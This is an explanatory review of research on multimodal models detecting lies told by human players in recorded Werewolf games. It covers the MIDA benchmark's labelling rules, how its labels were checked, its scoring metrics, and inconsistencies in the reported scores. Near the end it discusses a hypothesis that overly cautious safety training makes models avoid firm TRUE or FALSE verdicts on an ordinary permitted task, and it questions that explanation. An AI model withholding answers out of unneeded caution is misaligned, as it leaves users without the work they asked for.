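# Deception detection and multi-party social reasoning in multimodal models: what current evidence shows

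## What it means to detect a lie in a group conversation

Automatic deception detection uses a person's words, voice and behaviour to judge whether they are lying. For a long time, researchers mostly studied single speakers. More recently, they have begun to test multimodal models (large language models that accept images, video or sound as well as text) on conversations among three or more people. Much of this work uses recordings of Werewolf, a party game in which some players lie about their secret roles while the others try to identify them.

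*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of the one-round version, One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Each player receives one card, and three spare cards lie face down in the centre. During the "night", everyone closes their eyes, and certain roles wake in a fixed order. Werewolves identify each other, and a Werewolf with no partner may look at a centre card. The Seer may look at another player's card. The Robber may swap cards with another player and look at the new one. The Troublemaker may swap two other players' cards without looking at either. Then everyone talks and votes, and the villagers win if the group votes out a Werewolf.

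Suppose four people are playing. Dev says, "I'm a Villager." Ana says, "He is. I'm the Seer, and I looked at his card." Carla says, "Not any more. I was the Robber, and I took it." Then Ben says, "I'm the Troublemaker. I swapped those two afterwards, so he's the Werewolf now."

Ben is lying. He is the only Werewolf, and during the night he looked at a centre card and found the Troublemaker, so he knows that no real Troublemaker will contradict him. A listener who has not seen the cards has to work this out from what the players say and do. It helps to know who is speaking and whom they mean. In a transcript, "those two" might mean Ana and Dev, but perhaps only seeing Ben point at them would confirm it. The listener also needs to know what information each player could have had. A real Troublemaker never sees the cards, so even an honest one could only guess that Dev had ended up as the Werewolf.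 The order in which people speak matters too. Ana and Carla both spoke after Dev had named his card, so two Werewolves covering for each other could have said the same things. Ana's story would have been much harder to fake if she had named the card first. The players' statements give some reason to doubt Ben but don't prove that he is lying, and researchers have to test whether a hesitation in his voice or a look on his face would be enough to tell.

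### Lies, falsehoods and deception

Dev's opening line was also false, but he did not lie, because Carla had swapped her Robber card for his Villager card while his eyes were shut. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. On the most widely accepted definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to tell another person something you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it, so a lie can turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators about a comrade's hiding place by sending them to the cemetery, where the comrade happens to be. The prisoner lied under this definition, even though he did not deceive anyone about where the comrade was.

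Unlike lying, deceiving requires that someone end up with a false belief, though some philosophers also count keeping a person ignorant. It does not require a false statement, or any statement. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. If her boyfriend concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him with a true sentence, and a system that only sorts statements into true and false will miss it. If everyone at the table sees through Ben, he has lied without deceiving anyone.

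Games raise a further difficulty because Werewolf players expect to hear lies. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that you cannot lie to someone who has agreed to be told untruths. The contemporary philosopher Thomas Carson ties lying to contexts in which speakers vouch for what they say, and he thinks two hardened negotiators who both expect false statements about their limits are not vouching for anything. On either view, Ben's bluff may not be a lie. Carson objected to a rival definition because it would mean a notorious liar could not lie to people who distrust him, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his own definition seems to have the same result. The traditional definition avoids this puzzle, since Ben wants the others to believe him and so has lied. Kang and colleagues use something close to this definition and count a statement as false when the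 speaker knows it contradicts the facts they have. The dispute doesn't change their scores, but it is one reason to be careful about treating a bluff in a game as a stand-in for a lie to someone who expects the truth.

All of this concerns AI models detecting lies told by people. Detecting whether a model is itself lying is a separate problem.

### How a model receives the conversation

A model judges a statement from material that someone has prepared, rather than by watching and listening at the table. Kang and colleagues gave each model the rules of the game, the conversation so far, and the statement to judge, with its time and the speaker's name. They withheld the players' roles, the night actions and the votes. In some tests they added one or three still frames from the video, or a crop of the speaker's face or body. They used audio software to measure the loudness, pitch and jitter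 (small irregularities in the pitch) of the speaker's voice, and turned the measurements into a written description of how agitated or steady the speaker sounded. The model had to return a verdict with a brief justification.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each converted into a long list of numbers. For a picture, a second network usually divides the frame into small squares and produces a similar list for each square, so that Ben's sentence and the view of the table end up in one sequence. If each frame takes a few hundred tokens, one minute of ordinary video takes hundreds of thousands, so researchers sample a few frames and drop the rest. A half-second glance can easily fall between the sampled frames. Some models convert sound into tokens directly. A model that receives only a description of the voice has no access to anything the description leaves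 out.

A "multimodal" score is hard to interpret without knowing what input the model received. In Kang and colleagues' results, the main scores for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, are the same, to one decimal place, as its transcript-only scores.

The tokens affect one another through a mechanism called attention. When the model processes the word "he" in Ben's sentence, it calculates a weight for each of the other available tokens and draws more information from those with large weights. If training has gone well, Dev's name gets a large weight, and perhaps so do the squares of the picture that show him. Attention between words and parts of a picture is called cross-modal attention. The model repeats the calculation through many layers, with several sets of weights in each, so it can identify who "he" is at one point and what that person claimed at another. The model learns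 these links in training, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that "he" will draw on Dev's face rather than Carla's, which is nearby in the same frame.

### Scoring the verdicts

Most talk during a game consists of questions, guesses and jokes that nobody could check. Kang and colleagues' benchmark, Multimodal Interactive Deception Assessment (MIDA), therefore has a NEUTRAL label alongside TRUE and FALSE. In its recordings of novice players, 84.5% of statements are labeled NEUTRAL. This imbalance makes some measures misleading.

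In a hypothetical set of 100 statements, 85 are NEUTRAL, 10 are TRUE and 5 are FALSE. Model A answers NEUTRAL every time, so its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right, is 85%. Model B uses all three labels but makes more mistakes, and its accuracy is 79%.

The other measures are calculated for one label at a time. Suppose B called nine statements FALSE and three of them were lies. Its precision for FALSE is three out of nine, or 33%. B found three of the five lies in the conversation, so its recall is 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays nearer to the lower figure, and here it is 42.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so the five lies count as much as the 85 neutral remarks.

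| | Model A: always NEUTRAL | Model B: tries all three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 79% |
| F1 for NEUTRAL | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| F1 for TRUE | 0 | 44.4 |
| F1 for FALSE | 0 | 42.9 |
| Macro-F1 | 30.6 | 58.5 |

Model A never detects a lie but still has the highest accuracy. Kang and colleagues found a similar result on the novice recordings, where always answering NEUTRAL got 84.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 30.5. The best of the twelve models they tested reached only 76.4% accuracy. They had already concluded in an earlier version of the study that simple accuracy was inadequate for this material.

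*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) shows that guessing among three labels has an expected macro-F1 of at most 33.3. On the novice recordings, guessing all three labels equally often gave 23.7. The benchmark's binary accuracy is the share of TRUE and FALSE statements that received the right label. Random guessing scores about 33% on this measure, rather than 50%, because the model may also answer NEUTRAL, which counts as wrong.

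Binary accuracy can also be misleading. In the example above, a model that always answered TRUE would score 67% and miss every lie. Of the twelve models, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, had the highest binary accuracy on the novice recordings, 68.5%, but its F1 for FALSE was zero because it did not correctly identify any lies.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name macro-F1. One averages the F1 scores for each label, while the other averages precision and recall across the labels before combining them, which can give a heavily biased model too high a score. The MIDA scores appear to use the first formula, since GPT-4o-mini's F1 scores of 36.1, 9.1 and 88.3 on the novice recordings average to exactly the 44.5 that Kang and colleagues report.

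### From one speaker to a whole table

*Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015) introduced a collection of clips from public court hearings. Defendants have strong reasons to be convincing, whereas earlier work had often asked volunteers to lie in a laboratory, where little depended on whether anyone believed them. According to *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*, by Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, each clip shows a single person whose face is visible most of the time, and the transcripts keep only that person's words, even when a lawyer is asking questions. The labels came from verdicts, exonerations and police checks, so their reliability depends on that of the courts and the police. Şen and colleagues doubted that anyone could know the truth of every clip, so they classified the 59 people rather than individual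 clips.

Research then moved to conversations between two people. *Box of Lies* (Soldner, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea, 2019) used 25 videos of a game from Jimmy Fallon's American talk show. One player describes a hidden object, truthfully or not, and the other guesses whether the description is true. The audience can see the answer. The 68 rounds gave 1,049 utterances, of which 862 were deceptive and 187 truthful. The study balanced the two groups so that guessing would score 50%, then trained a conventional classifier on hand-coded facial expressions, words and features of the dialogue. The best result, on the guests alone, was 69%; words alone gave 66%. Some of the dialogue features counted how many true and deceptive utterances the speaker had produced so far, which a listener in the middle of a game would not know. A later paper on the same videos, *Multimodal deception detection using automatically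 extracted acoustic, visual, and lexical features*, did without the hand coding and reached 73%. The game is still simpler than a group conversation, because everyone knows which player may be lying and that player has only one person to deceive.

A 2010 study predicted the outcomes of Werewolf games from who spoke and who interrupted. Research on groups took a larger step with *Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022; published at a conference in 2023). *Werewolf Among Us* contains video and transcripts of 199 games with four to six players each. Of these, 151 came from YouTube and 48 from Ego4D, a large research collection of everyday video. Eight of the Ego4D games were of a related game, The Resistance: Avalon. Annotators labeled 26,647 utterances by persuasion strategy, such as accusing someone, defending oneself or declaring a role. They did not mark whether the utterances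 were true, so a true accusation and a false one would get the same label.

Kang and colleagues added truth labels to part of this material. They reconstructed by hand what each player had done during the night and used that record to label 2,360 statements, 819 from the Ego4D games and 1,541 from YouTube. They describe the deception in these games as high-stakes, which seems overstated because a liar who gets caught loses only one round. Speakers in the courtroom clips face serious consequences, but researchers can't be sure whether their statements are true. In the games, researchers can use the record of the cards to work out what a player knew when speaking.

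## How statements are labelled true, false or neutral

In everyday life, a researcher can rarely find out what a speaker believed. If a colleague says she never saw your email, her mail program may show that someone opened it, but she could have clicked past it or forgotten it. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, nearly everything a player can be sure of when the discussion begins comes from a few looks at cards, and a camera can record those looks.

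Lai and colleagues had people note each player's first card, last card and vote. These records show who was a Werewolf but not who looked at which card. If Ana says she is the Seer and looked at Dev's card, the records can confirm that she was the Seer but not that she looked at Dev's card, because all the cards would be in the same places if she had looked at Ben's. Kang and colleagues added a record of the night actions that includes the target of each one, so it can be used to check whose card she looked at.

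### The rules that decide who knows what

The group chooses the cards for each game from twelve roles. In the full night order given by Kang and colleagues, the Doppelgänger goes first, looks at another player's card and takes on that role. The Werewolves wake next, and then the Minion, who is on their side, finds out who they are without revealing himself. The two Masons, who belong to the village, then see each other. The Seer may then look at either one player's card or two centre cards. The Robber and the Troublemaker follow. The Drunk then swaps his card for one from the centre without looking at it. The Insomniac goes last and looks at her own card.

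Because of this order, some information goes out of date before anyone speaks. The Seer looks before the Robber, the Troublemaker and the Drunk move any cards. The Robber sees the card he has stolen, but the Troublemaker may move it straight afterwards. If all these roles are in play, only the Insomniac can be sure which card she has in the morning.

A player's final card decides which side they are on, even if they do not know what it is. Someone who started as a Villager and ended up with a Werewolf card wins only if no Werewolf dies. The player with the most votes "dies", and if there is a tie, all the tied players die. One role, the Tanner, wins only by dying, so a good Tanner tries to look guilty. Villagers sometimes lie too, for instance by pretending to be the Seer, so a lie does not prove that a player is a Werewolf.

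### Five statements from one round

Kang and colleagues compare each statement with what the speaker privately knew at the moment of speaking. If K is that knowledge and S is the statement, the rule is:

- TRUE if K entails S, meaning that S must be right if everything in K is right
- FALSE if K entails that S is wrong
- NEUTRAL if K does neither

Suppose the same four players deal again, using two Werewolves, a Seer, a Troublemaker, a Robber and two Villagers. Ana and Ben get the Werewolf cards, Carla is the Seer and Dev is the Troublemaker. During the night, Ana and Ben learn that they are both Werewolves. Carla looks at Ana's card and sees a Werewolf. Then Dev swaps Ana's card with Carla's. Ana now has the Seer card and Carla has a Werewolf card, but neither of them knows it.

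| Speaker | Statement | What the cards show | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | "Ana is a Werewolf." | Ana has the Seer card | TRUE |
| Ana | "No, I'm the Seer." | Ana has the Seer card | FALSE |
| Ben | "I don't think Ana's a Werewolf." | Ana has the Seer card | NEUTRAL |
| Dev | "I swapped Ana's card with Carla's." | He did | TRUE |
| Dev | "Ben is a Werewolf too." | He is | NEUTRAL |

Carla is wrong about the cards but is honestly reporting what she saw, so her statement falls under what Kang and colleagues call the "outdated information" rule. Ana is right by accident. She believes she is a Werewolf and is trying to hide it, so her statement is FALSE under the "failed lie" rule. Dev has no information about Ben, so his correct accusation is NEUTRAL under the "lucky guess" rule. Ben's remark is NEUTRAL because he presented it as an opinion, which makes it a "strategic opinion".

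These labels fit the usual idea of a lie better than a simple comparison with the cards would, but they don't quite follow from the formal rule. Carla knows that a Troublemaker may have acted after her, so K entails only that Ana had a Werewolf card when Carla looked, and "Ana is a Werewolf" should be NEUTRAL. So should most claims about who someone is now, including Ana's. The detailed rules avoid this by treating the last card a player saw as something the player knows, which is sensible because there would otherwise be very few lies to detect.

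Ben knows what he thinks about Ana, so his own knowledge can contradict his statement "I don't think Ana's a Werewolf". But the researchers have a record of the cards and not of his opinions, so in practice the labels cover only claims about the game that someone could check against the night actions.

Other cases are harder to settle. Once Dev has spoken, Carla has reason to think she is now a Werewolf, and reason to hide it. If she then says "I'm the Seer", whether she is lying depends on whether she believes Dev. Kang and colleagues' rulebook has no rule for things players learn from one another, or for statements that make two claims, such as "I'm a villager and she is the werewolf", an example from Lai and colleagues. If a real Villager with no other information says this, the first half is TRUE and the second is a guess. The whole line is NEUTRAL under the formal rule, so the label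 doesn't record that the speaker told the truth about their own role.

Kang and colleagues also write at one point that a player's final role determines whether their statements are truthful. That would make Carla a liar and Ana honest. This rule contradicts the rest of their rulebook and is probably a mistake.

The tested models receive a shorter set of instructions, with a one-sentence definition of each label but none of the special rules about outdated information, failed lies, guesses or opinions. A model that answers FALSE to Ben's remark is marked wrong, even though it may have understood exactly what he was doing.

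### The deception that counts as neutral

Ben saw during the night that Ana was a fellow Werewolf, and he wants the others to believe she isn't. His statement is labelled NEUTRAL because he added "I don't think". If he had said "Ana isn't a Werewolf", it would have been labelled FALSE, although the attempt to mislead is the same.

Players can also mislead others without saying anything that counts as false. Kang and colleagues give the example of a lone Werewolf who has seen one Villager card in the centre and announces that all the centre cards are safe. They treat this as an overgeneralization and label it NEUTRAL. Questions, suggestions and statements about how someone intends to vote are also NEUTRAL, so a Werewolf who asks "If Dev's a Werewolf, who's his partner?" casts suspicion on Dev without making a claim that would count as true or false.

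The earlier version of the study breaks statements down by type. In the novice recordings, only 3.8% of statements declaring a role were NEUTRAL, compared with 88.8% of accusations and 60.2% of defenses. Some of those accusations were honest guesses and some were attempts to frame an innocent player, but the labels don't separate them. The same breakdown shows that at most 41 of the 819 novice statements (5%) were FALSE.

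A broader definition gives very different results for the same game. In *What People Choose Not to Say*, Bian, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced InfoCon, a benchmark that sorts clips from films and Werewolf games into six ways of handling information. They judged 69.1% of the Werewolf clips to be inconsistent with truthful communication. Evasive answers made up 41.6% of the Werewolf clips, and plain fabrication only 7.8%. The 69.1% isn't directly comparable with MIDA's figure, because InfoCon uses moments when someone had information to reveal or hide, whereas MIDA includes jokes and small talk.

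MIDA is therefore best understood as a test of whether a model can detect statements about cards and night actions that the speaker knows are false. A model with a perfect score might still not recognize what Ben was doing.

### Who assigned the labels

MIDA uses the 151 YouTube games and the 40 Ego4D sessions that were not games of Avalon. Lai and colleagues had selected the YouTube games from the top search results, keeping those that showed the game's outcome. An automatic service transcribed the speech, and people corrected the text and the speakers' names.

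The Ego4D games, including the few Avalon games, average about 121 utterances each, and the YouTube games average about 138. At those rates, MIDA's 2,360 statements equal the talk in about 18 complete games. That is little data for drawing conclusions about how well models understand groups, even if the statements come from more than 18 games.

Kang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, to label each statement as true, false or neutral. They gave it the rulebook, the transcript and a file listing each game's players, first and last roles, night actions and votes. The model first reconstructed the night step by step, then went through the transcript line by line, labelling each statement and briefly explaining its choice. Labelling all 2,360 statements took about six hours and cost about $50.

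People reviewed a sample of 20% of the 819 novice statements, about 164, and revised the labels where they saw fit. The original labels matched the revised ones in 96.6% of cases, so the reviewers changed five or six labels.

Part of this agreement comes from the large number of NEUTRAL statements. Two people who assigned labels at random, but each used NEUTRAL 84.5% of the time, would agree on roughly 73% of the statements. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. On these assumptions, 96.6% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.87, which is still high.

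A bigger problem is that the checkers saw an existing label and decided whether to change it. People tend to leave a plausible answer alone in borderline cases, such as whether a hesitant claim is a fact or an opinion. The checkers changed few labels, but they might have chosen differently if they had started from scratch.

The errors could also be more common among factual claims, the statements that matter most. Kang and colleagues reported the binary accuracy of two models on this sample before and after the corrections. GPT-4o-mini went from 22.2% to 25.6%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from 48.9% to 53.5%. These percentages are consistent with 45 factual claims before the corrections and 43 afterwards, so at least two of the 45 must have become NEUTRAL. If all the corrections affected factual claims, about one in eight of those labels was wrong.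 A random fifth of the novice statements should contain only about 25 factual claims, so the checkers may have worked on whole stretches of conversation rather than on statements picked one by one.

Correcting a few labels can noticeably change a model's scores. After the corrections, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's binary accuracy rose, but its macro-F1 fell from 56.1 to 51.0. Small gaps between models on MIDA are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

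In an earlier check, Kang and colleagues compared human and model labels on 5% of the data, about 68 statements at the time, and found lower agreement, at 87.8%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have the same scores on the novice recordings in both versions of the study, which suggests that the labels for those recordings did not change. The higher agreement in the later check is therefore probably due more to the sample or the method of checking than to better labels. The later check also left out the YouTube statements, which make up about two thirds of the benchmark and come from more experienced players.

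Bian and colleagues tested their InfoCon labels more strictly. Two graduate students labeled 100 clips using the same evidence as the AI system that produced the original labels, but without seeing those labels or each other's answers. The human labels matched the originals in 86.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.819, and the students agreed with each other in 83.0%. These percentages are lower than MIDA's, partly because InfoCon has six categories, but they are better evidence that other people would independently choose the same labels.

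Gemini 2.5 Pro is also among the twelve models that Kang and colleagues tested. It doesn't see the cards during the test, but it may separate claims from opinions the same way it did when labeling, and the benchmark would count that as correct. Any advantage from this is hard to see in the results. On the novice recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 26.0% of factual claims correctly, well below GPT-4o-mini's 39.4%.

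### Several benchmarks, one set of games

Much of the research in this area is based on the games that Lai and colleagues collected. *Modeling Multimodal Social Interactions* (Lee, Lai and colleagues, 2024) added about 11,000 labels to these games for three tasks, usually known together as MMSI (multimodal social interaction understanding). A model must identify whom a speaker is addressing, whom a word such as "he" refers to, or which player's name is missing from a sentence.

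*Towards Online Multimodal Social Interaction Understanding* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents OnlineMMSI, which uses the same tasks and recordings but gives the model only what had happened up to that point. *Omni-MMSI* (2026) uses the same two collections and starts from raw sound and video. InfoCon takes 11,243 of its 29,480 clips from 151 Werewolf games in Lai and colleagues' collection, and the rest from 15 films.

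These benchmarks test different things, so it is still informative if a model does well on one and badly on another. But poor results on MIDA, MMSI and OnlineMMSI are not three separate findings about group conversation, because the benchmarks involve many of the same people, sitting at the same tables and playing mostly the same game. Even the games within the collection aren't fully independent, since most of the original videos contain several games, often with the same players. Anything that makes these recordings unusually hard, such as a wide camera angle that leaves faces small, could lower scores on all the benchmarks at once.

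Because of this overlap, a model trained on InfoCon may also have been trained on some of the games in MIDA. Bian and colleagues kept each game's clips together in either the training or the test data, but this protects only InfoCon's own results. Researchers would have to compare the two lists of games before testing an InfoCon-trained model on MIDA. The YouTube videos are also public, so some models' original training data may include them.

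### Lying with permission

The players have agreed to be lied to and have little at stake, which also limits what we can learn from these games about other lies. In Werewolf, the cards largely decide who has something to hide, whereas a person who lies to the police or to a spouse has chosen to do so and may have a lot to lose. Listeners are in a different position too, since people in ordinary conversation mostly assume they are hearing the truth. Outside the game, a false accusation can seriously harm an honest person rather than being part of the fun.

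Practice also changes how people play. In the earlier version of the benchmark, 30.0% of the experienced YouTube players' statements offering evidence were FALSE, compared with 11.5% of the novices'. The numbers are small (18 of 60 statements and 11 of 96), and the random dealing of cards could explain some of the difference. Still, the experienced players have presumably told similar lies many times before, which few people have done with a lie that matters to them, and some may have been performing for an audience.

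These differences probably affect the reading of faces and voices more than they affect logical reasoning. A player who notices that a supposed Troublemaker claims to know something no Troublemaker could have seen is reasoning much as a detective does when comparing a suspect's story with the evidence. But if liars sometimes give themselves away because they are afraid or ashamed, a game in which they feel neither is a poor place to learn the signs. Kang and colleagues say that MIDA's ground truth does not carry over to real-world deception, and they warn against using models trained on it in police interviews or hiring. Elsewhere in the paper, they say only that the transfer "remains to be validated". The recordings can't settle the question, because they contain no lies with serious consequences.

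Players who agree to a game also haven't necessarily agreed to take part in research. The Ego4D players gave informed consent for the recordings. An ethics board approved Lai and colleagues' project, and the group requires data users to promise not to use the data for purposes such as deception, manipulation or harassment. For the YouTube games, Kang and colleagues rely on the videos already being public. Neither group reports asking the YouTube players whether researchers could label their lies.

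## How well models judge statements in recorded Werewolf games

Kang and colleagues tested twelve models on MIDA without training them on the task (zero-shot). Six were commercial: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic. The other six, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, were open models small enough to run on a single graphics card. An earlier version of the study, MIVA (Multimodal Interactive Veracity Assessment), tested six models. It used the same 819 novice statements but only 543 statements from the YouTube games, compared with 1,541 in MIDA.

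Kang and colleagues describe all twelve models as multimodal and write that each statement came with an image and audio, but three of them (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) accept only text. On the novice recordings, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each have the same main scores as they have from the transcript alone. The published prompt has no place for a picture. The researchers could have attached pictures separately, but it seems more likely that most or all of the main results come from the transcript alone, so they are weak evidence about whether models can read faces.

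### What the models had to answer

The prompt includes the rules, the conversation so far, and a note that players' information is private and anyone may lie. It also describes the model as an expert analyst of the game. If the model is judging Ben's statement "I'm the Troublemaker", it can compare it with Ana's and Carla's earlier claims, but not with anything said afterwards.

The model answers seven questions about the statement. Six are yes-or-no questions about whether the speaker declares a role, accuses someone, defends themselves, offers evidence from the night, asks a question or calls for action. Lai and colleagues had applied these categories of persuasion strategy to the same games. For the seventh question, the model labels the statement TRUE, FALSE or NEUTRAL. The model's written justification doesn't count towards the score.

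Models were moderately good at recognising strategies. On the novice recordings, GPT-4o had the best average F1 of the commercial models, 59.0, but small language models that Lai and colleagues had trained on labelled games had already reached 61.0. Questions are easy to spot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.1 on them, but no commercial model got above 36.5 on defenses, which can look like almost any other remark. GPT-4o assigned all six strategy labels correctly for 63.2% of statements. That is only 10.7 percentage points better than a model that answered "no" every time would have done, because 52.5% of the novice statements contain none of the six strategies. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 46.6%, which is below that baseline.

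### The verdicts

The table gives the results for seven of the models. Binary accuracy covers only the factual claims, the statements labelled TRUE or FALSE.

| | Novices: binary accuracy | Novices: F1 for FALSE | Novices: macro-F1 | YouTube: binary accuracy | YouTube: F1 for FALSE | YouTube: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 29.9 | 51.2 | 28.6% | 41.6 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 9.1 | 44.5 | 34.0% | 34.9 | 53.4 |
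| GPT-5-mini | 10.2% | 4.1 | 36.5 | 11.7% | 14.2 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.0% | 19.2 | 44.2 | 28.6% | 33.1 | 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.7% | 5.9 | 35.2 | 4.4% | 12.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.9% | 0.0 | 48.8 | 12.7% | 11.3 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.5% | 0.0 | 34.2 | 45.2% | 16.2 | 35.4 |
| Always NEUTRAL | 0% | 0.0 | 30.5 | 0% | 0.0 | 28.2 |
| Random guessing | 33.1% | – | 23.7 | about 33% | – | – |

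Kang and colleagues published the two floors for the novice recordings. The YouTube floors are calculated here from the reported scores.

GPT-4o has the highest macro-F1 on both sets of recordings, and GPT-4o-mini has the highest binary accuracy of the commercial models. The baseline for its 39.4% is the 33.1% from random guessing among the three labels, not the 50% of a coin toss.

GPT-4o-mini may be no better than random guessing on this measure, because the novice games contain few factual claims. If 84.5% of the 819 novice statements are NEUTRAL, 127 are not, and the reported binary accuracies match fractions of 127. GPT-4o-mini's 39.4% is 50 right answers, compared with 42 for the random guesser. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 31% to 48%, which includes the random guesser's 33%. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the claims as independent and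 players repeat themselves. A model that wrongly labels Ben's claim to be the Troublemaker as true will probably make the same mistake each time he repeats it.

The YouTube scores are consistent with a total of 409 factual claims, of which GPT-4o-mini got 139 (34.0%) right. The confidence interval is about 30% to 39%, which again includes the one-third guessing rate. However, the models are not simply guessing. They don't get two thirds of the NEUTRAL statements wrong, as a random guesser would, and GPT-4o's macro-F1 is well above both baselines.

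### How many lies did they catch?

Llama-3-8B judged 87 of the 127 claims in the novice recordings correctly but identified none of the lies, so all 87 must have been true statements. The novice recordings therefore contain at most 40 lies, and a model that labeled every statement TRUE would have had a binary accuracy of at least 68.5%.

MIVA's breakdown by strategy implies about 11 false statements among those offering evidence and 4 among those with no strategy. These groups can't overlap, so there were at least 15 lies. The novice half of the benchmark therefore contains between 15 and 40 lies, and catching one more would raise a model's recall by 2.5 to 7 percentage points.

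GPT-4o did best on these lies, with an F1 of 29.9 for the FALSE label. A score that low means that either it missed at least 70% of the lies or at least 70% of its FALSE verdicts were wrong, or both. Qwen2.5-VL-7B caught none of them, even though it had the second-highest macro-F1.

Most models have a higher F1 for FALSE on the YouTube recordings, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are better at judging experienced players, because these players lie more often. Kang and colleagues report that 51.6% of the experienced players' statements declaring a role were false, compared with 18.9% of the novices'. When lies are more common, a verdict of FALSE is more likely to be right by chance, so precision rises even if the model's judgment stays the same.

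### A rule that does nearly as well

Even macro-F1 can give a good score to a method that detects no lies, such as a rule that labels every declaration of a role TRUE and everything else NEUTRAL.

This rule's scores on the novice recordings can be calculated from MIVA's breakdown. Of the 53 role declarations in those recordings, 41 are TRUE, 10 are FALSE and 2 are NEUTRAL. The rule correctly labels the 41 true declarations and 690 of the 692 NEUTRAL statements. Its F1 is 94.7 for NEUTRAL, zero for FALSE, and between 50 and 59 for TRUE, depending on how many of the 127 claims were lies. Its macro-F1 is therefore between 48 and 51, about the same as GPT-4o's 51.2 and higher than at least ten of the other eleven models' scores. Its overall accuracy is 89%.

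The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the rule uses human labels to find the declarations, and whoever wrote it knew that most of them were true. Finding the declarations is the easier part, though, since GPT-4o-mini identified them with an F1 of 84.4. A macro-F1 of around 50 on this material is not evidence that a model can tell lies from honest statements. The F1 for FALSE is more informative about that ability, but in the novice recordings it is based on very few cases.

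### Scores that don't fit together

Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent with each other. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the novice recordings was 74.0%, or 606 right answers out of 819. Of those right answers, 35 were for factual claims, so the other 571 were for the 692 NEUTRAL statements, which gives a recall of 82.5% for NEUTRAL. The highest F1 possible with that recall is 90.4, which would require GPT-4o never to have labelled a factual claim NEUTRAL, but Kang and colleagues report 92.4.

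All twelve models likewise have a higher F1 for NEUTRAL than their accuracy allows, but on the YouTube recordings only Llama-3-8B does. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's macro-F1 of 48.8 is also slightly off, since its three F1 scores average 47.3.

Accuracy and F1 may have been calculated on different sets of statements. The two scores would be consistent for every model on the novice recordings if the F1 calculation left out 90 to 100 NEUTRAL statements that the accuracy calculation counted as wrong, perhaps because of a formatting fault. This is only a guess, but it matters for the striking result that no model was as accurate on the novice recordings as one that always answers NEUTRAL. If GPT-4o's F1 is right, its accuracy was between 77% and 86%, a range that includes the always-NEUTRAL score of 84.5%. Claims that depend on the accuracy figures, or on gaps of a few points in macro-F1, should wait until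 someone recalculates the scores from the models' answers.

### Which model is best?

The models' ranking can change with the statements tested, even if the scores are right. In the hand-checked sample of novice statements, Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to have got 22 of the 45 factual claims right on the original labels and GPT-4o-mini only 10, although GPT-4o-mini ranked higher in the full results. On the other 82 claims, GPT-4o-mini must then have got 40 right and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only 21. Someone who had seen only one of these groups would have been confident about which model was better, and might have been wrong.

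GPT-4o's results also changed between the two versions of the benchmark. In MIVA, it got 15.0% of the YouTube claims right and came third of six models in macro-F1, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini. In MIDA, it got 28.6% right and came first of twelve. The scores are consistent with totals of 147 claims in MIVA and 409 in MIDA, so chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. The mix of statements also changed, with the share of false role declarations among experienced players reported as 28.6% in MIVA and 51.6% in MIDA. The model may have changed too, since the researchers requested "gpt-4o" without specifying a version and received whichever one OpenAI was serving.

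Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly judged 6 of 127 novice claims and 18 of 409 YouTube claims. It scored far below GPT-4o-mini on both sets, and these gaps are too large to be explained by a few odd statements. But its low scores may reflect a tendency to answer NEUTRAL more than an inability to follow the game.

### Why the models prefer NEUTRAL

Kang and colleagues offer two main explanations for the low scores on factual claims. The first is "overly conservative alignment", meaning that training intended to make models cautious has made them avoid firm verdicts. The second is that the models lack a theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, know or intend.

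Caution is a plausible explanation, since companies train their models not to make unfounded accusations, but it would have to mean a general reluctance to commit to an answer. The most hesitant models also avoided calling honest Villagers' statements TRUE, which accuses nobody. On the novice recordings, the F1 for TRUE was 8.4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 16.0 for GPT-5-mini. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing versions of a model from before and after safety training, but the benchmark includes no such pair.

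The results are even weaker evidence about theory of mind. If the first player to speak says "I'm a Villager", even a listener who understands other people very well can't know whether it is true. A listener can check other claims, such as Ben's claim about which card Dev ended up with, against what the speaker could have known. The published scores don't separate claims a listener could have judged from those nobody could, so a low score might come from poor reasoning or from a lack of evidence.

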